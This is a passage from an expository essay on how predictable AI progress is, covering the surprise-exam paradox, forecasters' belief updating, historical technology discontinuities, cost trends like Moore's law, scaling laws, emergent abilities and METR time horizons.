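Roy Sorensen's solution, which builds on earlier work by Robert Binkley, avoids this objection. The students know on Sunday that the announcement is true, but if Thursday passes without an exam, they lose that knowledge. By then the announcement amounts to "the exam is tomorrow and you don't know it". Sorensen calls this a blindspot for the students, because it may be true, and the teacher's colleagues can know it, but the students can't. An exam on Friday would therefore still be a surprise, and the student's argument fails at its first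 step. Anyone who accepts this solution must also accept that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything and without learning that the teacher is unreliable.

The solution also connects the exam to the preface. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the announcement is a set of blindspots joined by "or": the exam is on Monday and the students don't know it, or it is on Wednesday and they don't know it, or it is on Friday and they don't know it. People can't rationally believe a blindspot of their own, but they can believe that one of several is true. The author's belief that the book contains a mistake has the same form, as does a forecaster's belief that at least one of a hundred advances will arrive unexpectedly.

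Some of the puzzle goes away if surprise comes in degrees. Chow describes an unpublished idea of Karl Narveson's, in which a teacher chooses the chance of an exam on each day of a five-day week to maximize the average surprise. An exam surprises the students more if they thought it was less likely that morning. The best chances are about 16%, 17%, 17%, 18% and 32%. Almost a third of the exams fall on Friday, when they surprise nobody, so the teacher can make a surprise likely but can't guarantee one.

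A longer period makes surprise more certain. Suppose each morning before the last brings a 20% chance of an exam, if there hasn't been one yet. The exam is left until the last day 41% of the time in a five-day week, but less than 1% of the time in a 25-day term. Over the term, the students can therefore be more than 99% sure that the exam will come on a day when they thought it unlikely. With AI there is usually no last day by which a jump must have happened, so the student's argument, which starts from the last day, doesn't apply.

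### Conclusions and feelings

People can also be astonished by something they had predicted. Carlsmith's essay on the danger that AI might destroy humanity begins with his observation that many people become much more worried when an impressive model appears. If they had expected a model that good, their worry should on average have stayed the same.

He explains the pattern partly by separating what people conclude, which he calls the head, from what they feel, the gut. His head expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the latest ones, his gut reacted as if this were news. In April 2023, he saw a paper about 25 AI agents that organized a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that we are living in a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like it.

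The paper was therefore not a surprise in the forecaster's sense, however it felt to him. A historian who identifies surprises by how astonished people were will count some events that those people had expected. The historian may also miss real surprises. Carlsmith finds that people sometimes react very little to an AI advance they had thought would frighten them, because it arrives while they are sitting in the same old apartment and seems ordinary.

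A gap between reasoned belief and gut feeling can also distort probability estimates. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that outstripped people in science and strategy, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. If he had expected to put the chance at 20% once such machines existed, for example, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 13%. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon afterwards.

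It isn't always right to defer to a later, more frightened self. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, that one ought to believe now whatever one foresees believing later, needs exceptions for bad memory and impaired judgment. Carlsmith considers whether to defer a judgment call, and he trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then.

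Growing worry can also be both predictable and rational. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their estimated risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely and carries a small risk can expect to become more worried in the same way. But the missing sign alone can't justify the passengers' going from 8% to 50%.

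### Do forecasters change their minds too much?

Predictable revisions are hard to detect in a single forecaster, because almost nobody writes down the chance of every revision they might make. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that requires only the probabilities a person gave over time. The test measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability, so uncertainty is largest when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who updates by Bayes's rule, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

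In the proof, a probability moves from p to q. The movement, (q − p)², minus the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so this difference averages zero.

The forecaster at 30% passes the test. They have a 20% chance of moving to 70%, which is a movement of 0.4², or 0.16, and an 80% chance of moving to 20%, which is a movement of 0.1², or 0.01. Their average movement is therefore 0.04. Their uncertainty starts at 0.21 and will be 0.21 at 70% or 0.16 at 20%. That averages 0.17, so their uncertainty also falls by 0.04 on average.

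A person whose forecasts keep swinging back and forth without becoming more certain will fail a test of correct updating. Someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and eight swings between 20% and 80% exceed that.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty fell. Volunteers whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the pattern in the second half, which suggests a personal habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much when the researchers left out the smallest bets.

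Psychology offers some explanations. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs when news arrives. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If people who forecast AI progress do the same, they will overreact to small benchmark gains and underreact to a real break in the trend, but neither paper tested AI forecasts.

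A forecaster can pass the movement test and still be badly wrong, because the test mainly detects a tendency to swing back towards 50%. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, even though they could have started higher. Finding out whether AI forecasts have missed in one direction requires comparing them with what happened. The test also doesn't work on a series of estimates in hours or years, unless the forecaster has said how uncertain each one was. Someone who reports only what the latest evidence suggests, and ignores everything earlier, can be perfectly calibrated and still fail the test because they change their mind far too often.

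### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Conservation of expected evidence assumes that the forecaster has a fixed list of the evidence that might turn up, with a probability for each item. Real forecasters don't have a complete list. They can add an item for "something I haven't thought of", but then they have to guess how it would change their minds without knowing what it is. Suppose a forecaster gives unlisted news a 10% chance and guesses that it would move their forecast to 50%. When the news arrives, they may decide that 90% or 5% makes more sense. This is coherent if the forecasts they might end up with average 50%, but they had little basis for choosing 50%.

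The theorem also assumes that people change their probabilities only by applying Bayes's rule to new evidence, but in practice they also change them by thinking for longer. Carlsmith isn't sure that he received enough evidence after 2021 to justify doubling his estimate, and he suspects that the first figure was wrong. He imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. If the theorem's assumption held, a change that large would be almost impossible, but it can easily happen when someone is making up the numbers.

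He therefore warns against using the theorem to defend an old estimate. A forecaster who gave a jump a 0.1% chance last year and now thinks 20% is right should say 20%, even though last year's estimate implied at most a one-in-200 chance that it would ever rise that high.

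## How regularly has technology jumped ahead of its trends?

A forecaster who no longer trusts last year's 0.1% can start instead from a base rate drawn from the history of technology. The earlier calculation, with eight surprises in twelve years, used an invented record. AI Impacts compiled a real record of jumps, which aren't necessarily surprises, by following 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and measuring how many years ahead of trend each new result arrived.

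### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts counted a result as a jump if it was more than ten years ahead of trend, and as a large jump if it was more than a hundred years ahead. It found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, and 39 of them were large. Many came from records so short, sparse or bumpy that the next point could have fallen almost anywhere. A researcher therefore called a jump robust only if they judged it a clear break from an established trend. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust. They came from ten events, since one event can make several related trends jump at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten.

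| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
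| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

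These events have little in common. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, while the Great Eastern was a commercial failure whose holds never filled. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for years before anyone wanted one. It was inaccurate and fired a small shell, but the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable counts as a jump of two thousand years because the measure was the time to send 140 characters.

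Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or one jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, someone watching 38 unrelated trends would expect a jump about every 26 years. Jumps accounted for 1.4% of new data points in an average trend, but 14% of its total progress. In trends that had at least one jump, they accounted for 38% of total progress.

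The 0.1% is an average of the separate rates for each trend, so a short modern record counts as much as one that goes back to the pyramids. If one trend had a single jump in 50 years and another had one in 5,000, the average of their rates would be about 1% a year, but pooling the years would give two jumps in 5,050 years, or about 0.04% a year. When AI Impacts pooled the years for its trends, it got about 0.02%. But the pooled figure gives most of the weight to ancient centuries with poor data, so neither figure is obviously right for a modern technology.

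### Cases chosen because they looked sudden

Both figures probably overstate how often an ordinary technology jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking for examples online, offering a bounty for them and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then favored measures that seemed most likely to contain a jump. The 32% is therefore the share of promising candidates that passed the test.

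AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for this reason. The true figures could still be higher, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace also reports that they found many jumps where they weren't looking for them, which made her think jumps were more common than she had previously thought. She said further checking might add or remove one or two robust events, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

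Even among the candidates, 18 trends had no jump of more than ten years. Penicillin caused no such jump in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker. Fame for transforming an industry is evidently a poor guide to whether an invention broke a trend.

### The same ships on two curves

The number of jumps also depends on the trend that progress is measured against. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential growth unless a trend was very clearly something else, and did not generally search for a better fit. For example, the jumps in the Royal Navy's ships disappear if the trend is a hyperbola.

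HMS Warrior, launched in 1860, measured 6,039 tons, compared with 4,116 for the record holder of the year before. If tonnage should grow by a fixed percentage, Warrior was 77 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) gives the alternative as

tonnage = 1/(c × year + d)^(1/3),

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. On this curve 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line. The line reaches zero in about 1869, at which point the formula gives an infinitely large ship. A ship launched in 1860 could therefore be at most nine years early, however big it was, because every possible size was due by 1869. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, shrinks from 416 years ahead to 11 for the same reason.

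The hyperbola removes these late jumps by predicting something impossible, whereas more than forty years passed before anyone built a ship longer than the Great Eastern. A real jump also has a plausible physical cause, since Warrior had one of the first iron hulls on an armoured warship and the seams of the largest wooden ships were already straining.

The hyperbola does better on the earlier ships, fitting them without a jump even though they were launched decades before the curve goes to infinity. Ville de Paris (1795), Hibernia (1804) and Queen (1839) were 25 to 41 years ahead of the usual trends, but AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in any of them. Their apparent jumps are more likely to come from fitting the wrong curve. A count that assumes simple curves will include some such jumps, and Grace found a sign of this across the whole collection. All ten trends that looked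 linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while trends that kept one shape were only about half as likely to have any.

### Fifty technologies from a list

One way to avoid the selection problem is to pick the technologies before checking whether they jumped. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

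This sample is fairer, but it relies on a reader's impression rather than measurement. Sempere lists the Wright brothers as a big jump in aviation, while AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, by a British jet in 1956. Both findings can be right, because AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier points to define a trend. It therefore can't detect a jump by the first working example of a technology unless that technology can be compared with older ones on the same measure, as aeroplanes could be with ships in 1919. This is a serious omission for a forecaster worried about wholly new abilities.

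Sempere also estimated that technologies that have a big jump at some point do so at a rate of about 1% a year. He left out printing, whose jump came in the fifteenth century, and timed the other 11 from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. The average wait for a jump was 88 years. If he had included printing and timed each technology from its first mention, the average would have been 1,055 years, which gives a rate of about 0.1% a year.

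The 1% figure also leaves out every technology that has not had a big jump. Suppose the other 38 on the list have each gone 150 years without one. Adding those 5,700 years to the 969 years before the first big jumps in the 11 technologies gives one first jump per 606 years, or less than 0.2% a year. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a technology will ever jump should use a figure closer to this one.

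To compare his list with the 32%, Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That leaves four technologies in 50, or 8%, which suggests that choosing promising cases inflated the 32% about fourfold. The main weakness of this comparison is the guess of a third, but it is also inexact because a technology such as aviation covers many separate trends.

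### Do jumps arrive at a steady rate?

The Poisson forecast assumed a steady rate. Too few measurements survive from before 1800 to test that assumption for jumps. Most of the jumps that Grace reports came after 1800, which could mean either that jumps became more frequent or that people began to keep better records.

The twentieth century has better data and does not show an increase. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900, which include some jumps of less than a century of progress, had happened by 1960, but nine events are too few to show a trend in either direction. If the rate had been constant over the 120 years, there would still be about a 9% chance that seven or more would fall in the first half. Some of the records also stop well before 2020, so later jumps were less likely to be on the list.

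Better evidence links jumps to changes in the pace of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The annual gain in airspeed records went from 16 miles per hour to 129. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

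Part of the pattern comes from the method. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts adopts the faster rate only after two jumps in a row, so a single lasting change of pace can be recorded as two jumps. Something like this happened with the pyramids. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and then five Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. The first, Djoser's, is on the list of ten. The second also counts as a large jump, but Grace judged it not robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser.

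The totals in AI Impacts' study suggest that jumps cluster in certain trends. If the 88 jumps had fallen at random across 38 equally jump-prone trends, they would have reached about 34 of them, but they occurred in only 20. The 14 large, robust jumps occurred in 12 trends, about as many as expected by chance. The clustering therefore appears mainly among smaller or less certain jumps, where bumpy data and the two-in-a-row rule have the most influence. This is only a crude test, because the trends differ in length and some overlap.

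Four of the ten large jumps came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, so they are not independent samples of technology in general. A burst of progress can also end as suddenly as it began. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

AI may be changing pace in the way technologies did in Grace's 14 trends, since reasoning models brought both a jump and faster progress on most of Epoch AI's measures. Grace's pattern suggests that the faster progress would matter more to a forecaster than the jump, but the pattern doesn't show how long faster progress lasts.

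### Chess, images and the ten-year threshold

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was chess ratings, which rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it by a wide margin and helped turn the field towards neural networks. Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, which is based on only two earlier years of results.

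Two smooth trends are weak evidence about AI, as Grace acknowledges. The ten-year threshold also makes it very hard for progress in a fast-moving field to count as a jump. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every six months, so a ten-year jump would take about twenty doublings at once, or a factor of a million. If one model could handle twelve-hour tasks, the next would have to handle tasks that take a human expert more than a thousand years.

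By this standard, neither Claude Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead nor a three-year lead counts as a jump, although three years is long enough to upset most plans made about AI. A base rate of 0.1% for jumps of more than a century is therefore almost no help in estimating how often AI will run months or years ahead of its trends. Estimating that would require a new count with a lower threshold, using AI measures chosen in advance.

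### Smooth only in hindsight

Some critics think that counting jumps on graphs misses what makes progress surprising. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that progress may look gradual once people know what to graph, even if it was sudden by the measures they cared about at the time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to advance more gradually, citing the smooth progress of technologies such as computers and ships.

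They disagreed about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. But the writer Gwern objected that you can't tell from perplexity scores at what point a model becomes useful. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-3's score correctly without knowing that the model would be able to do new things.

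Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast gradual change in other measures too, including benchmark results, spending on AI and the jobs it does. If those were the wrong measures, he said, his critics should propose better ones. Yudkowsky doubted that economic measures would give much warning, partly because regulators might keep useful AI off the market until much more powerful systems existed.

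Few jumps need not mean few surprises, because people may find a smooth trend only in hindsight. But some trends were visible at the time, since anyone could have followed the chess ratings and the ImageNet results as they came out. Choosing a measure in hindsight can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump in the time to send 140 characters, but it would have been no advance if historians had measured the time to send a long letter.

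Christiano also argued that measures improve more smoothly when many people work hard on them, because they find the easy gains early and leave fewer for a sudden leap. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, to a lack of earlier interest, and expected fewer such leaps as investment grew.

Grace's data loosely fit the idea that more effort makes progress smoother. The 16 trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three measures of overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, had none. However, those three were particularly hard to measure, and Grace did not test the idea directly.

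### Is there any precedent for AI?

Another objection is that none of the 38 trends resembles AI closely enough to supply a base rate. The forecast can depend on the comparison, since ships and chess programs suggest gradual progress while nuclear weapons and the evolution of human intelligence suggest sudden change. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should reason about how AI works instead of comparing analogies, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that he kept returning to the comparison with human evolution.

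He expects AI to be different mainly because it could improve itself. Past rates of progress in computer chips reflect how fast human engineers think. If AI made that thinking a million times faster, we would have no reason to expect the next generation of chips to take as long as the last.

Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should build gradually. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. A mediocre stage might exist but last a month or less.

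Events since then support Christiano's view of the order of the stages. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while people still did part of the work, and AI had been helping to write code for years before that. This is evidence against AI's mediocre stage lasting only a few weeks, but there could still be a sharp threshold ahead.

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that advanced AI is unusually prone to jumps and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". On that view, a historical rate is a reasonable starting point, which can then be adjusted for particular facts about AI. Sempere tried this in 2020. His list suggested roughly a 10% chance that a technology would ever have a large, robust jump, and about a 1% chance per year if it was going to have one. He raised these to 30% and 2% for AI, but admitted he had no principled way of choosing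 the new figures. Together they imply a 0.6% chance per year, six times the historical rate of 0.1%.

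## Can many sudden jumps add up to a steady trend?

If the yearly chance of a jump equal to a century of progress is 0.6%, there could still be any number of smaller jumps. Researchers may make many advances a year that nobody can foresee individually, but the total may still be as predictable as an insurer's yearly payouts for house fires. How predictable the total is depends on how many advances there are, how much they differ in size, and whether they arrive independently.

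### A hundred jumps a year, or four

If jumps of equal size arrive at random and independently, at an average of N a year, as in a Poisson process, the number in any one year has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of √N, which is 1/√N of the average. With 100 jumps a year, the yearly total varies by about 10%, so a graph of progress would look nearly straight. With four a year, the total varies by about 50%. About one year in 55 would then bring no progress at all, and about one in 20 would bring at least twice the average.

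Progress can seem erratic from year to year but steady over decades. If a technology averages four jumps a year, it will have about 40 in a decade, and that total varies by only about 16%.

The averaging works much less well if a few jumps are much larger than the rest. Suppose an average year has 99 jumps of size 1 and one of size 100. The yearly total averages 199. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of each rate times the size squared, or 99 × 1² + 1 × 100² = 10,099. The standard deviation is therefore about 100, or 50% of the average. An average of four equal jumps a year would give the same percentage, because almost all the variation comes from the big jump, which doesn't happen at all in 37% of years. If the sizes have a fat enough tail, the total stays erratic however many jumps go into it.

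Jumps that arrive together also average out poorly. If a hundred advances a year come in random batches of ten, because one discovery makes nine others possible, the yearly total varies by about 32%, as much as it would with ten independent jumps.

Most technological progress multiplies rather than adds, but the same reasoning applies. A hundred improvements that each cut a cost by half a percent reduce it by about 39% in total. On a logarithmic scale, each cut is a step of the same size, so a year with many small cuts appears as a nearly straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same line is an exponential curve.

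### Moore's law and 52 other technologies

Moore's law is the best-known trend of this kind. Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Engineers kept up this pace for decades through many separate advances in materials, optics and design. Chipmakers also used the prediction as a timetable, which may explain some of the trend's regularity.

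Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well trends like this one hold. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and Japanese beer. This selection probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out cases such as nuclear power, whose costs had risen.

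In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

In this model, the shocks are permanent. If solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, the model does not predict a return to the old trend line, so next year's forecast starts from the new price.

For transistors, μ is −0.50, a fall of 39% a year, and the typical shock is 0.24, or about half the size of the trend. About four equal jumps a year would produce that ratio. The same conversion works for other technologies in the study.

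| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical shock as a share of the trend | Equal jumps a year that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 48% | 4.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Computer memory | 36% | 84% | 1.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 99% | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 150% | 0.4 |

The last column is only a rough guide to how uneven progress was, because costs can rise, which improvements alone could not cause, and some of the noise comes from prices and poor data. But even transistors, the standard example of steady progress, advanced much less evenly from year to year than a hundred equal jumps would have. Their trend looks smooth because people usually see several decades of it at once.

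To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in some past year, fitted a trend to the last six years of data, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts. In theory, the expected squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes behind the forecast, in this case five. The first term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast, and the second from having misjudged the slope. The two are equal at five years. At twenty years they are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from a wrong slope rather than from later surprises.

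The real errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. Good and bad years both tended to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. They found little evidence of fat tails, which suggests that giant jumps did not dominate these costs. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

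Another possible fix is to use a different curve, such as Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total amount ever produced instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two methods and found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Switching methods would therefore have prevented few of the surprises.

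A forecast of this kind can be useful without naming any invention. Using 33 years of price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also found that forecasts improved with more history, up to 16 yearly changes, as one would expect if slopes rarely change. Some slopes do change, since the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell until about 1980 and then rose, and over very long periods computing has progressed faster than exponentially.

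### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Language models have a smooth trend of their own. Their loss is a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text, and it is the logarithm of the perplexity score that Gwern criticized. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to a model's size, data and computing power. For size, the usual form is

loss ∝ N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In a family of open models called Pythia, α was about 0.083. A model ten times larger therefore had a loss about 17% lower, and halving the loss would take a model more than 4,000 times larger.

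Specific abilities can improve much less steadily than average loss. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports arithmetic results for several sizes of the model. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got fewer than 10% right. A forecaster could not have predicted from the scaling law for average loss that addition would improve so much at that step.

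*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues, called this an "unusual combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. They thought it was awkward for safety because predictable improvement encourages companies to build larger models, while unpredictable capabilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when people use them.

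Some abilities stay hidden even after training. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples. Several months after its public release, they found that it could also reason step by step. The loss curve was already complete by then, so these surprises came from people learning to use an existing model.

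### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how sudden gains could produce a smooth loss curve. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that each skill is either learned or not. Some skills help with a large share of text and others with very little. If the skills are ranked from most to least useful, skill number k helps with a share of predictions proportional to

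k^(−(α + 1)).

A well-trained model learns the most useful skills first. After it has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from the skills it hasn't learned. Their contributions add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each skill uses the same number of parameters, a model twice as large learns twice as many skills, and loss falls with model size by the same power law as in real models.

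The jumps in this model are extremely unequal. With α = 0.4, the first skill helps with about 630 times as much text as the hundredth. The loss falls smoothly because the largest gains come first. If the skills arrived in random order, it would fall very unevenly. Once the model has learned n skills, each new one removes only about α/n of the remaining loss, or 0.4% after a hundred skills. The trend is steady because of this fixed order, rather than because random jumps average out.

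Michaud and colleagues tested this mechanism on an artificial task. A small neural network received a string of 100 random bits and had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and the frequencies of the versions followed the power law. As the researchers increased the training data from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the network went from failing to solving each version at a fairly definite point, roughly from the most to the least frequent. The average loss fell smoothly, as predicted.

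The pattern is less clear in real language. The researchers recorded how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell at several. The researchers suggest that the tokens with more gradual improvement depend on several skills, learned at different sizes. That is plausible, but assuming enough skills can explain almost any curve, so these tokens are weak evidence for the theory. The largest Pythia model also did not follow the power law that fitted the other six.

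Later papers disagree about how models learn these skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports Michaud and colleagues. But it also suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, in which case the smooth total may not be made up of many sudden jumps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a "domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another. It finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. The domino model seems closer to published results on the effect of longer training, but it also fails in some cases. A smooth loss curve alone therefore doesn't show whether the underlying gains were sudden.

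Even if the quantization model is right, a forecaster can't use it to work out which skills matter. The loss weights a skill by how often it helps to predict text. A skill that helps with one word in ten million would barely change the average loss, even if that skill was finding security flaws in banking software.

### Sudden abilities or strict marking?

Many seemingly sudden abilities may look that way only because of how researchers score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that most of these abilities appear emergent because of the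 choice of metric.

To illustrate the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If three models get each token right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and errors are independent, their chances of a fully correct answer are about 0.6%, 11% and 60%. Accuracy on single tokens rose steadily, but the scoring makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

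GPT-3's results on addition fit this account fairly well. If an answer has four digits and the errors are independent, raising the share of correct answers from 10% to 80% requires raising accuracy on each digit from about 56% to 95%. That is still a large gain, but some of its suddenness may come from a gap in the data. The GPT-3 series had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy could have risen gradually in that range without anyone seeing it.

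Strict marking is sometimes the right choice, however. Someone who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little benefit from an answer that is 90% right, so the ability becomes useful to them suddenly, even if a gentler metric shows steady progress. And a forecaster can use the gentler metric only if they thought to measure it beforehand. (Whether such metrics can show when an ability will appear is a separate question.)

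The choice of metric also can't explain every sudden jump. Loss on a single token gives partial credit, since it falls as the model puts more probability on the right answer, yet Michaud and colleagues found tokens on which it dropped suddenly. These were extreme examples, and gradual improvement was more typical. Strict metrics probably exaggerate many jumps, but some changes seem to be abrupt even without them. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how many such changes there are.

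METR's time horizons appear to have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to jump across the 2-to-30-minute range without having improved very much.

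### How steady is the time horizon?

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks that human experts have also done, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours much faster than they do.

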